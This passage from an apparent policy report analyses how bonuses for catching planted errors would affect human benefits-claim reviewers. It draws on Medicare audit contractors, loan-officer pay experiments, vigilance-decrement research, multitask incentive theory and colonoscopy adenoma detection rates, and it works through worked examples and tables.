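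The rule therefore resembles a bonus for catches with no penalty for false alarms, yet the auditors did not flag everything they read. In 2011, 57% of their manual reviews found no error, 37% found an overpayment and 6% found an underpayment. The need to give reasons that could survive an appeal probably restrained them. This need works like the requirement to supply a right answer, and here the hospital does the checking.

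Appeals expose only the mistakes that hospitals contest. Suppose hospitals contest half of all mistaken demands and win 80% of those appeals. The firm would keep its fee on 60% of its mistakes, and would still earn an average of $750 from a mistaken demand for $10,000.

Appeals are also a poor way to count mistakes. Suppose auditors demand money on 1,000 claims and are wrong about 200 of them. Hospitals appeal 150 of the demands, including 100 of the mistaken ones, and win those 100. The hospitals could report that they win 67% of their appeals, and the auditors could report that only 10% of their findings are overturned, but the true error rate is 20%. A limit on the share of all findings that are overturned would also give auditors a reason to add demands too small to be worth contesting.

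The recovery programme grew quickly after 2011, when Medicare first let the firms challenge hospital stays as medically unnecessary. The number of audits rose by 537% between 2010 and 2012, and the amount reclaimed rose from $229 million to $3.15 billion a year. Much of this growth reflects the wider remit, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the fee. In 2013 Medicare barred the firms from challenging the necessity of stays that spanned two midnights, and by 2015 it had paused the programme to investigate complaints from hospitals and others in the industry.

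Shi nevertheless estimates that Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on the audits. About 90% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and the rest from reclaimed payments. Shi used the two-midnight rule to test whether patients were harmed. Patients who reached an emergency department just after midnight were less likely to stay for two midnights than those who arrived just before, so their admissions were more likely to be audited. Hospitals admitted fewer of them once the rule took effect, but those patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

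This is good evidence that hospitals mostly cut admissions of little value, but it doesn't show how many of the auditors' findings were right. Hospitals also spent $178 to $218 on administration, mostly at the start, for every $1,000 that Medicare saved.

The benefits office should not expect savings on this scale from rewarding overrides. Hospitals changed their behaviour because they expected audits, while the office's software will keep making the same mistakes until someone uses the overrides to correct it. The office also pays for false alarms itself, unless it leaves claimants to appeal against them. And the auditors found errors in 43% of the claims their algorithm sent them, so their suspicions were more likely to be right than they would be if only 2% of claims had errors. The 43% may be too high, though, because the auditors' employers profited from finding errors.

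### Loan officers who pay for bad approvals

Banks have often given loan officers the opposite incentive by rewarding them for approving loans. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) reports an experiment on how different kinds of pay affected the decisions of commercial bank loan officers in India. An early draft of the paper lists three schemes: a reward for every approved loan, a weak reward for approved loans that performed well, and a strong reward for good loans combined with a penalty for defaults.

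The strong incentives led officers to put more effort into screening applications and to make more profitable decisions. Officers were penalized for approving bad loans and gave up a reward when they rejected good ones. A reviewer who earns money only for overrides gives up a reward by missing an error but faces no penalty for a false alarm.

Pay also changed how officers judged the applications. Cole and colleagues found that even officers with many years of experience rated the same loans as significantly less risky when the pay scheme was permissive. If reviewers respond in the same way, a reward for catches might make ordinary claims look more suspicious, and asking reviewers to write down how sure they were would not correct for it.

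The comparison is limited because it eventually becomes clear whether approving a loan was a mistake, which usually isn't the case for accepting a benefit claim. The loan officers also assessed loans themselves, with no automated decision to defer to.

### Ways to discourage false alarms

The most direct remedy is to charge reviewers for each false alarm, but the effect depends heavily on the size of the charge. The table shows what Marta would do if she earned $10 for each of the 50 planted errors she caught, paid a charge for every false alarm on the other 950 claims, and chose the criterion that earned her the most. To keep the arithmetic simple, it leaves out the software's own errors.

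| Charge per false alarm | Detection rate (planted errors) | False alarm rate | Weekly bonus from reading | Best weekly bonus without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | $500 | $500 |
| $0.53 | 83% | 17% | $328 | $0 |
| $2 | 60% | 5% | $205 | $0 |
| $10 | 27% | 0.6% | $78 | $0 |

A charge of 53 cents is just enough to make blind overriding unprofitable, and it gives Marta the strongest reason to read. At $2 she behaves roughly as she does now. A charge of $10 pushes her back towards accepting, even though it sounds fair because it matches the reward. She would let nearly three-quarters of the planted errors through and gain only $78 a week from reading, which may not be worth the effort.

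The right charge also depends on how common errors are. If the office planted errors in 2% of claims instead of 5% and kept the $10 reward, a charge of about 77 cents would have the same effect as the $2 charge in the table.

To apply any charge, the office has to know which overrides were mistaken. It could recheck them all. At Marta's present rate, that would mean rechecking about 48 false alarms a week on top of the software's real errors. Or it could verify 50 correct decisions in advance and charge only for overriding those. Since she would be tested on only one correct decision in 19, the charge would have to rise from $2 to $38 to give the same incentive. Her average bonus would stay the same, but many people would avoid overriding anything doubtful if a single mistake could cost them $38.

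Charges for false alarms also stop working once they have used up a reviewer's bonus. Tom, who catches 60% of errors but overrides 30% of correct decisions, would earn $300 a week and owe $570 at $2 per false alarm. If the office can't reduce his bonus below zero, his next false alarm costs him nothing. In an experiment by Cole and colleagues, limits on how much officers could lose similarly reduced the effect of the strong incentives.

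The office could avoid separate charges by using a combined score, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. This gives Marta 55 points, Tom 30, and zero to anyone who accepts or overrides everything. But the score penalizes false alarms only lightly. Correct decisions are so common that wrongly overriding one has little effect on the false alarm rate, and at a prevalence of 2%, one catch offsets 49 false alarms. Marta would score highest with a criterion of zero, which would produce 168 false alarms a week instead of 49.

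Overall accuracy, another combined score, has the opposite fault. At a prevalence of 2%, it is highest when Marta catches only 14% of errors. The office could choose a point in between by subtracting four times the false alarm rate from the catch rate. Marta would then score 40 and have little reason to change how she reviews. Any such weight reflects a decision about how many unnecessary second looks one corrected claim is worth, and the office should make that decision openly before it announces the score.

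Paying for sensitivity itself would, in theory, remove the need to choose a weight. But the score becomes unstable for someone who almost never raises a false alarm. With 50 correct test claims, one false alarm instead of none could change Marta's score a lot, and she could not tell whether she had improved or been lucky.

A false alarm ceiling keeps the reward for catches but withholds it from anyone who overrides too many correct decisions. The rule is easy to explain, and it would disqualify Tom. But false alarms below the ceiling carry no penalty, so a reviewer has no reason to avoid them until the limit is close. After that, the next override could cost the whole bonus, and the reviewer may accept a decision even when it looks wrong.

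Chance makes the ceiling stricter than it appears. Suppose the office tests Marta on 50 correct decisions and allows her to override two of them. With her false alarm rate of 5%, she would exceed the limit 46% of the time. To reduce that risk to about 8%, she would have to lower her false alarm rate to 2%, and her detection rate would fall from 60% to about 44%. The office would need either to use more test claims or to set the ceiling above the false alarm rate it wants.

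Finally, the office could delay the bonus until colleagues have rechecked the overrides or claimants have had time to appeal. This costs little to run and would catch some mistakes that a quick recheck misses. However, Cole and colleagues found that deferring pay weakened the effect of strong incentives on loan officers. A reviewer who cares less about a payment next year than one this month will put less effort into reading, and reviewers mostly accept the automated decision on claims they haven't read. If the office also pays for catches after a year but criticises false alarms the next morning, it raises the criterion for overriding, just as a larger charge for false alarms would.

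## Whether pay keeps attention up over a shift

Marta's detection rate of 60% is an average over the week. She might catch 70% of errors in the first hour of a shift and only 50% in the last, so claimants whose files she reviews late get a worse check. A bonus could raise both rates without narrowing the gap.

### How far attention falls

Psychologists call the decline in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of it in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half-hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

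*Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) cites a 15% drop in detection within 30 minutes on a monotonous task. In a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, sensitivity fell between the first and last parts of a watch by an average of 0.71 times the random variation in the scores. Swets had earlier reviewed the experiments of the 1970s and put the loss at about 20% in the studies that found a significant loss.

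A 20% loss would reduce Marta's sensitivity from 1.9 to about 1.5. If her criterion stayed the same, her detection rate would fall from 60% to about 53% and her false alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 7%. But her detection rate could also fall to about 53% for other reasons. If she wanted more evidence before overriding, her false alarm rate would fall to about 3%. If she read as well as ever but accepted one claim in eight without looking, her false alarm rate would fall to about 4%.

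Klein and Feltmate conclude that people often become more cautious as a watch goes on, but researchers still disagree about whether they also become less sensitive. Many observers raise almost no false alarms, so growing caution can look like a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. One group also saw the names of other animals, which are easier to mistake for the targets than household objects are. Using only responses to the targets and these lures, the researchers found that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

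Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a new study by McCarley and colleagues that also found changes in caution, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task.

Most of these experiments used signals that appeared only briefly. Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view. Marta's claims stay on her screen until she decides, and she sees only 25 an hour, while laboratory observers often see one item every second or two. Only one condition in the meta-analysis presented symbols, such as letters or digits, at a slow rate with everything needed for the judgement in view at once, and it showed no loss of sensitivity.

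A tired reviewer is therefore more likely to stop opening documents, or to let doubtful decisions pass, than to lose the ability to read a payslip. The office could check whether detection declines over a shift before paying to prevent it. If it planted ten errors in each of a reviewer's shifts, after about a month it would have 50 results from the first two hours and 50 from the last two, enough to reveal a large drop in that reviewer's detection rate.

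### Why it falls, and what pay could change

According to the depletion account, sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource that only rest restores. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) explain in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that, on this account, a reward might lead people to commit more of the resource and so perform better throughout, but it shouldn't make their performance decline less steeply.

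Other accounts explain the decline as a change in priorities. In the opportunity-cost model, attention spent on one task is unavailable for others, including daydreaming, and people withdraw it when the task no longer seems worth what they are giving up. If so, pay could make the decline less steep, as long as reviewers still have enough to gain near the end of the shift.

Changing expectations could also explain the growing caution, even without fatigue. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which found that people at first overestimate how common targets are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Paying reviewers for the errors they catch could counteract this, but would also produce more false alarms. But experienced reviewers already know that errors are rare, so this cause should matter less at the benefits office than in a laboratory.

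These explanations can all be partly right. Lupiáñez and colleagues argue that no single theory accounts for the evidence, but they cite recent experiments by Drody and Schwartzman and their colleagues in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline.

### Experiments with money

American army researchers were among the first to study the question. Bergum and Lehr reported 14 vigilance experiments in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (1963), and in 1964 they found that paying people for their performance improved it.

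Michael Esterman's group in Boston later measured the overall level of attention separately from its decline. Participants watched photographs that faded from one to the next every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a button for every city, which made up nine in ten photographs, but not for the mountains that made up the rest. In the group's earlier study, some people got no reward, some could shorten the task by doing well, and others earned money, with or without regular updates on their total. All the rewards improved overall accuracy, but none detectably changed how fast it declined.

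Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, then tested whether the decline occurred because less money was at stake as the task went on. Participants started each paid task with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents whenever they pressed for a mountain. With about 75 mountains in ten minutes, they had roughly $18 at stake at the start, $9 halfway through and almost nothing at the end. In the other version, they would lose the whole $18 if they pressed for a single mountain with a green border. The researchers told them it would appear at random, but it always came after ten minutes, so the full $18 stayed at stake throughout the period analysed.

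Each experiment had 18 participants, who did two tasks in a row. The table shows the average change in sensitivity per minute. Only the declines of 0.07 or more were statistically significant.

| First task | Change per minute | Second task | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No reward | −0.11 | One large loss | 0.00 |
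| One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

People who had already practised kept their sensitivity up when the $18 was still to come. With small losses, they got worse even after practice. Among people who faced the large loss first, sensitivity declined steeply in one experiment but not significantly in another. Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar task makes extra demands that motivation can't fully offset.

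Their explanation is that the stakes stayed constant, but the incentive to attend to each picture may have risen. If participants knew roughly how long the task would last, they had more reason to expect the green border with each minute that passed without it. The $18 comes to 2 cents a picture at the start, when about 900 pictures remain, and 12 cents after ten minutes, when about 150 remain. In the version with small losses, the average stayed at 2.5 cents a picture.

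Experiments with steady payments have mostly matched the small-loss results. In *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making* (2020), Massar, Pu and colleagues asked 30 students to stop a running counter as quickly as they could, about 80 times in ten minutes. In one run they earned 10 cents for each response that beat their usual speed. In another they started with $8 and lost 10 cents for each response that didn't. Both schemes made the students faster than without pay by about the same amount, but the students still slowed down over the ten minutes. A second experiment with 30 other students had similar results.

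The students were willing to do a longer task to avoid a loss than to win an equal gain, but the threat of a loss did not make them work faster once they had started. This suggests that the benefits office would do little to improve reviewers' attention by paying a bonus in advance and taking it back from those who miss the target.

Money doesn't always raise even the overall level of performance. In a doctoral dissertation, Robison (2018) compared cash with the chance to leave the experiment early, and neither affected performance, though people who could leave early reported feeling more alert and said their minds wandered less.

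The best evidence that tired people can still respond to money comes from a longer task, used in a study by Hopstaken and colleagues that Esterman and colleagues describe. Over two hours, performance declined, and so did the widening of people's pupils in response to each item, which researchers use as a sign of mental effort. Both recovered when the experimenters then offered a reward. If the decline had come from running out of some mental resource, it should not have reversed without rest. But two hours is only a quarter of Marta's working day, and the study doesn't show how long the recovery would last.

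### When to decide the bonus

The design of a bonus matters more than when it is paid. These results seem to favor paying bonuses at the end of each shift, while the work is fresh, but the outcome of a daily threshold bonus can be decided early, just like that of a monthly one. With ten tests a day, a threshold of eight and immediate results, a reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors would know the outcome before the last test on about 70% of days.

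With a monthly bonus of 50 cents per catch, the amount still to be won hardly changes within a day. If there are 200 planted errors over 20 shifts, up to $100 is available when the first shift starts and $95 when it ends. In the ten-minute task with small losses, by contrast, the remaining amount fell to zero. The last claim of the day also counts as much as the first. If the opportunity-cost model is right, such a bonus should sustain attention better over an afternoon than the steady payments in the experiments did. However, 50 cents at the end of the month may seem too remote to matter late in a shift.

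The office could make it clearer that the final hour matters by letting one of the planted errors decide a $5 bonus for each shift. It would choose the error at random beforehand and reveal it only after the shift. The last planted error would be as likely to count as the first, so Marta could never conclude that the test was over. If the office told her the result immediately, she would have nothing left to win that day.

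On average, this pays the same as 50 cents per catch, so its only advantage would be psychological. It would sometimes deny the bonus to someone who had caught nine errors out of ten, the kind of unfairness that discouraged people in the Rome experiment. Much of the luck would cancel out over 20 shifts, since a reviewer who caught 80% of planted errors would win between 14 and 18 bonuses in most months. The office could not always put the deciding error last, as the Boston experiment did, because reviewers would soon notice.

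Employers could also pay extra for late catches, since the reward after two hours revived performance. But those participants had not known it was coming. Reviewers who knew that catches were worth double after three o'clock might skim cases before then to save their effort.

### Payments that may do harm

Some researchers argue that a very small payment is worse than none. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave Israeli students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students paid only a fixed fee averaged about 28 right answers. Those who also earned a tenth of a shekel (a few US cents) for each right answer averaged about 23, while larger payments raised the average to more than 34. One explanation is that people with no bonus work hard because the experimenter asked them to, but a tiny bonus makes them treat the request as a badly paid job.

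Later evidence doesn't support this as a general rule. In *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. Those paid a bonus of one cent per 1,000 points averaged about 1,900 points, compared with about 1,500 for those with no bonus. In the proofreading experiments by Ho and colleagues, a 5-cent bonus neither helped nor visibly hurt.

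Byrne, Kokmotou and colleagues (2020), in *The cortical oscillatory patterns associated with varying levels of reward*, tested small payments on a task that required sustained attention. The 29 participants did three ten-minute blocks in which they earned nothing, 1p or 10p for each fast response to a disappearing cross. Responses got faster as the payment rose, and the pattern was similar when the amount varied from trial to trial. But each person experienced all three rates, so 1p may have seemed better than it would have on its own. The more likely danger for the benefits office is that a token bonus achieves nothing while the planted errors still take up reviewers' time.

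Very large payments can also make performance worse. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Dan Ariely, Uri Gneezy, George Loewenstein and Nina Mazar offered villagers in India up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees for each of six games that tested memory, creativity or motor skill. Those offered the most, an enormous sum by local standards, did worst. American students who could earn up to $300 instead of $30 pressed keys faster but did worse at a task that involved adding numbers. Pressure seems to improve performance when a task needs only effort, and to disrupt it when people have to think.

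Enke and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, found no such harm when they offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for solving reasoning problems. The students spent about 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. In the Boston experiments too, participants performed better when they could lose $18 on one picture than when there was no reward.

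A monthly bonus of $100 is unlikely to make a salaried reviewer panic. Tying $500 to one rare error might, and the reviewer would panic on the claim that needed the most careful thought. Since the evidence on both extremes is mixed, the office would learn more from a pilot comparing two or three moderate amounts than from a rule about how much is too little or too much.

### Goals, feedback and rest

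Goals can have a similar effect to money. In *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting*, Strayer and Unsworth (2025) gave 80 students, none of whom received any money, a half-hour task in which they pressed a key to show where a target had appeared. Half had to respond as quickly as possible while keeping accuracy above 95%. The others had the same accuracy goal but a specific time limit, which tightened from 450 to 400 and then 350 milliseconds. The group with specific goals had fewer lapses of attention, and several of the usual signs of decline became weaker or disappeared.

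Strayer and Unsworth also summarise earlier experiments by Robison, Unsworth and Brewer. A specific goal reduced the decline in two of these experiments, but its effect on the slowest responses did not appear in another. A speed target would be a bad idea at the benefits office, because reviewers could meet it most quickly by not reading. A target for catching planted errors would avoid that problem, but reviewers can't tell how close they are to it unless the office reports the results.

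Feedback has been studied for longer than goals, but the results are inconsistent. Robison and colleagues showed 595 students 450 characters over nine minutes, each for a twenty-fifth of a second, and asked them to respond only to a zero, which appeared one time in six. All the students had a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks, and half of them saw their accuracy during it. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Feedback also reduced the decline in an 18-minute version with 99 students, but made no difference when the researchers repeated that version with 281 students at another university.

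The students at the second university had performed better from the start, and Robison and colleagues conclude that the benefit of feedback depends on cognitive ability. They also cite older studies in which false feedback helped, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from feeling assessed. In other studies, people still did better after the feedback stopped, so they may also have learned something about the task or their own lapses.

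Rest has the firmest support, since it should work even on the depletion account. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched a clock-like dial for an irregular movement while also responding to flashes of light. Their detection rate fell and their responses slowed, but a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. Switching tasks seems to help less than resting but more than carrying on. Moving Marta to telephone enquiries for an hour might therefore help without the office losing any working time, if someone else could take over her queue.

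Pauses as frequent as those in the dial experiment would take about 44 minutes of an eight-hour shift, enough time for Marta to review 18 claims. The office may need less break time than that, since her files don't appear every second. Unlike a bonus, breaks give her no reason to override a correct decision.

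## Errors that get less attention when others are paid for

A bonus for catching planted errors, which an office inserts into claims to test its reviewers, rewards them only for the kinds of error the office can plant. Swapping in the wrong year's income takes a minute, but other errors are much harder to stage. If the software correctly applies an unfair rule, people may disagree about the right answer. If the office removes a medical form from a file as a test, a reviewer who notices should write to the claimant, who would then be asked for a form they had already supplied. To test whether reviewers notice that the software refuses too many people from one district, the office would have to alter dozens of claims for a single test.

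Marta has 2.4 minutes for each claim. If she spends more of that time on income figures to earn a bonus, she may have less left for everything else.

### Two kinds of error, one reviewer

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such pay fear that teachers will drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing.

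In a two-task version, Marta spends t₁ hours a week looking carefully for the kinds of error the office plants, and t₂ hours looking for other kinds. Suppose the cost to her, in dollars, is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k t₁t₂ − m(t₁ + t₂)

Here m is the satisfaction she gets from an hour of careful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that people do some work without extra pay. The number k measures how an hour on one task changes the burden of an hour on the other. The burden rises if k is positive and falls if k is negative.

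Let α be the bonus she expects from each hour spent on the kinds of error the office plants. She adds hours to each task until one more hour on the planted kinds would cost her α and one more hour on the others would cost her nothing. Each cell of the table gives her hours on the planted kinds, then her hours on the others, with m set so that she would spend ten hours on each without a bonus.

| Bonus per hour on the paid kinds | Tasks compete (k = 0.5) | Tasks are independent (k = 0) | Tasks help each other (k = −0.5) |
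|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| $3 | 14 and 8 | 13 and 10 | 14 and 12 |
| $6 | 18 and 6 | 16 and 10 | 18 and 14 |

When checking for one kind of error leaves less attention for others, a $6 bonus nearly doubles the time Marta spends on the kinds that earn it and cuts her time on the rest by 40%. The office would see only her better score on planted errors. When checking for one kind helps her find others, the same bonus makes her better at finding both the paid and unpaid kinds.

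Which column applies depends on the reviewer and the error. Paul doesn't open files. To catch planted errors he would have to start, and he might then also notice that a form was missing, so for him each task probably helps with the other. Marta already opens her files, so spending more time on the income figures is more likely to leave her less time to think about what else should be there. Neither of them can find a pattern across a district in a single file, so almost all work on individual claims takes time away from finding that kind of error.

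Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case in which the employee cares only about total hours. Suppose Marta would willingly do 20 careful hours a week and didn't mind how she divided them. On a fixed wage, she would divide them as the office asked. Even a one-cent bonus for catching certain kinds of error would give her a reason to spend all 20 hours on those. If the neglected task is so important that the job is worthless without it, the best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even for an employee who doesn't mind risk. That condition doesn't hold at the benefits office, because a reviewer who caught only wrong income years would still do some good.

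In the less extreme cases, the office can calculate the best bonus. If an hour on the paid kinds is worth B₁ to the office and an hour on the others is worth B₂, the best bonus for a risk-neutral reviewer with this cost function is

α = B₁ − kB₂

With B₁ at $6 and B₂ at $8, the best bonus is $2 if the tasks compete, $6 if they are independent and $10 if they help each other. If the tasks compete and B₂ is $12 or more, the office should pay no bonus, however accurately it can measure whether reviewers catch planted errors. When the best bonus is above zero, luck in the score reduces it further for a reviewer who dislikes risk.

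Holmstrom and Milgrom support the model with evidence about contracts. Electronics companies, for example, were more likely to employ their own sales staff than to use independent agents when they found it hard to measure what each person sold. These contract choices fit the theory, but they don't show that any employee's attention shifted.

### What rewards do to the eye

In the model, Marta decides where to spend her time. Rewards can also draw people's attention when they are trying to look elsewhere. *Selection history* describes a 2011 experiment in which people searched for a red or green circle among circles of other colours. One of the two colours usually earned a large reward and the other a small one. The participants then had to find the odd shape among several. They were told to ignore colour and could no longer earn rewards. On half of the trials, one of the other shapes had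 a colour from the first task. People took longer to find the target when that shape had the high-reward colour, even though the target was the most conspicuous item on the screen.

In a companion paper, *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) made the distracting shape conspicuous as well. It slowed the search more if its colour had earned a large reward than if it had earned a small one, but this difference disappeared over several hundred trials. The same researchers later found, in *Reward predictions bias attentional selection* (2013), that previously rewarded colours distracted people most when they had just received a high reward and expected another, even though the new rewards were unrelated to those colours. By analogy, if the office stopped paying reviewers for finding wrong income years and started paying them for finding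 misread medical reports, the income figures might keep drawing their attention for a while.

*Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* raises a possible objection to the original experiment. People had looked for the rewarded colours hundreds of times, so habit could explain why they kept noticing them. Le Pelley and colleagues changed the task so that a distractor's colour showed how much people could win, but people earned the money only by responding to the target. Colours that signalled a large reward still slowed people down, which suggests that habit is not the whole explanation.

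Eye tracking has produced similar evidence. In *Reward Draws the Eye, Uncertainty Holds the Eye*, people looked first at the coloured distractor in about 28% of trials and at one of the grey distractors in 16%. Some of that difference may have arisen because colour stands out against grey, regardless of any reward linked to it. *Visual attention*, a 2026 review, still lists the influence of learned rewards among the topics researchers debate.

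Harry Bahrick, Paul Fitts and Robert Rankin (1952) asked people to follow a moving target while watching for occasional signals at the edges of their view. When the researchers offered more money, people followed the target better but responded less well to the signals. The participants may have concluded that the target mattered more and chosen where to put their effort accordingly, much as Marta does in the model.

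These displays are very different from a case file. The delays in the colour experiments were small fractions of a second, while Marta has more than two minutes to look again. A wrong income year also has no distinctive colour. The more plausible risk is that she adopts a strategy of checking the payslip first, because it often earns her money, and then closing the file. Evidence on that has to come from studies of longer searches by people experienced in their job.

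### A score that stops at the first find

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches for polyps (small growths) by drawing a camera slowly back through the patient's colon, and removes any that are found. Some polyps are adenomas, which can develop into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of screening patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A laboratory has to confirm each adenoma, so removing harmless polyps doesn't raise the rate.

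Unlike most scores in this field, a doctor's adenoma detection rate predicts harm to patients. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* cites a study in which patients of doctors with rates below 20% had 10 to 12 times the risk of developing colorectal cancer before their next scheduled examination, compared with patients of doctors with higher rates. In another study, each additional percentage point in a doctor's rate was associated with a 3% lower risk.

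The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma, so finding more in the same patient doesn't raise it. Suppose two doctors each examine 100 people and find at least one adenoma in 30 of them. One stops looking carefully after the first, which critics call "one and done", and removes 30 in all. The other keeps looking and removes 48. Both have a detection rate of 30%.

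A doctor could have other reasons to stop after finding one polyp. NEJM Clinician notes that doctors receive a flat fee for removing polyps, however many they remove in one procedure, so neither the score nor the fee rewards a second find. After removing a large polyp, the doctor also knows that the patient will return in three years, sooner than usual, and may worry less about leaving a small one behind.

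### How common the pattern is

*Adenoma detection rate is necessary but insufficient* (Wang et al., 2012) compared a teaching hospital with three other facilities serving the same population of American veterans. Among 3,318 patients, the detection rates were similar, at 28.8% and 25.7%, but doctors at the teaching hospital found 23.5% more adenomas per patient, and 28.7% more of the advanced ones.

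About half of that 23.5% comes from the small difference in detection rates. Among patients who had any adenomas, doctors at the teaching hospital found roughly 10% more. Wang and colleagues also classified 42% of the doctors at the other facilities as "none and done", meaning they fell short both at finding a first adenoma and at finding more. The study shows that the usual score can hide real differences in skill, but it is weak evidence that doctors stop looking after finding one adenoma.

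Fedewa, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence of ‘one and done’ in adenoma detection rates*, looked for "one and done" doctors in the records of 25,324 screening patients in New Hampshire. They counted a doctor as "one and done" if the doctor's detection rate was at least 20%, the national target at the time, but patients with any adenomas had fewer than 1.5 on average. Only 5 of the 69 doctors met both criteria, and all five had detection rates below 25%, which later became the target.

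More than half of the 69 doctors met the 20% target, so those five were at most about 14% of the doctors who did. The finding is reassuring, but it depends on a cut-off of 1.5, which was the average in New Hampshire. If most doctors had become a little careless after the first adenoma, the average would have fallen and few would have stood out. Fedewa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a validated measure of the practice.

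A good detection rate can also hide weakness at finding some kinds of growth. Klair, in *Serrated polyp detection rate and advanced adenoma detection rate*, reported that American doctors with adequate rates sometimes found few serrated polyps or advanced adenomas. Serrated polyps are easy to overlook and may account for up to 30% of colorectal cancers, but most are not adenomas and so do not count towards the score. These missed growths are the nearest parallel to errors that the benefits office can't plant. Doctors might have missed them anyway, so the finding doesn't prove that the score caused the neglect.

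Adenomas per colonoscopy is the main alternative measure. It divides all the adenomas a doctor finds by the number of examinations, so a second adenoma counts as much as the first. The two doctors in the example would score 0.30 and 0.48. However, a patient with six tiny adenomas counts as much as six patients with one each, and the laboratory has to examine each growth separately.

The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy may not identify careless doctors either. Omnicuris' *Evaluating adenoma detection and miss rates* (2026) summarises a study in which patients had two examinations, so researchers could count the adenomas missed in the first. Neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor the other substitute measures were significantly related to the share of adenomas missed. However, all the doctors had the same training and scored well, so they may have differed too little for any measure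 to detect it.

### Reports, publicity and pay

If the score encourages doctors to stop early, drawing attention to it should raise the detection rate more than the total number of adenomas found. The best example comes from a veterans' hospital in Indianapolis, where doctors began to receive a report card every three months. Their detection rate rose from 44.7% to 53.9%, according to Medical Xpress' *Assessing performance of colonoscopy procedures improves quality* (2013), but *Effect of quality metric monitoring and colonoscopy performance* (2016) reports no significant rise in the number of adenomas per colonoscopy. "One and done" would produce this pattern, but a small study could also find it by chance.

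A training programme called EQUIP, which gave doctors two one-hour classes and monthly feedback, produced a better result. Their odds of finding an adenoma rose by more than half. Healio (2015) reports that the researchers also counted adenomas per patient, to check whether doctors searched less carefully after finding the first one ("one and done"). That count improved by a similar amount. Feedback alone has had mixed results. Suradkar, Lebwohl and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Midyear Report Cards on Colonoscopy Quality Measures*, found no significant change among 15 doctors in New York who received a personal report each June.

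Public reporting seems to have had some effect. Abdul-Baki, Schoen and colleagues (2015) found that the detection rate rose from 34.3% to 39.2% at a centre in Illinois that took part in a public reporting scheme. They had no comparison group, so the rate might have risen without the scheme.

There is less evidence on the effect of payment. In the 2016 study, six doctors at a veterans' hospital in Pittsburgh learned by email that anyone with a detection rate above 25% would receive a performance incentive. Their combined rate was 46.4% at the start of the study and 47.8% under the incentive, which was not a significant change. This is a poor test of payment because none of the doctors needed to improve to earn the incentive. Even the lowest-scoring doctor had a rate of 31.4% over the whole study.

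The Pittsburgh doctors removed slightly more adenomas per examination under the incentive than before, so they did not start to neglect second adenomas. After adjustment for the doctor and the reason for the examination, the increase fell just short of statistical significance. The doctors also removed more polyps smaller than 5 mm, so closer searching may have led them to find polyps of less medical value.

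Two other reports differ on whether payment raises the detection rate itself. In *Detection rates of premalignant polyps*, monitoring and financial incentives together did not significantly change the rate at one centre, though its doctors already scored far above the standard. *Improving adenoma detection rate through feedback education and incentive* describes a hospital network that first based a bonus on the whole group's rate and, two years later, on each doctor's own. The rate rose significantly only after the individual bonus. This was a before-and-after comparison in a conference abstract, and it does not show what happened to detection of second adenomas.

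For most doctors, the detection rate is a quality measure. A low score may embarrass them or worry their employer, but they don't earn a set amount for each patient in whom they find an adenoma. Medicare adopted the rate as a reporting measure in 2014, and later included it in a programme that adjusts doctors' fees according to a combined score. Medical societies protested when Medicare decided to remove it for 2020, saying it was the only available outcome measure specific to these doctors' skill with the camera (MDedge, *Adenoma detection rate removed from 2020 MIPS, or was it?*).

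In colonoscopy, a flawed score with weak stakes has done little visible damage among professionals who care about their patients. A reviewer paid $10 for each claim in which she found an error would have a much stronger reason to stop checking a claim after finding its first error.

### Covering more kinds of error

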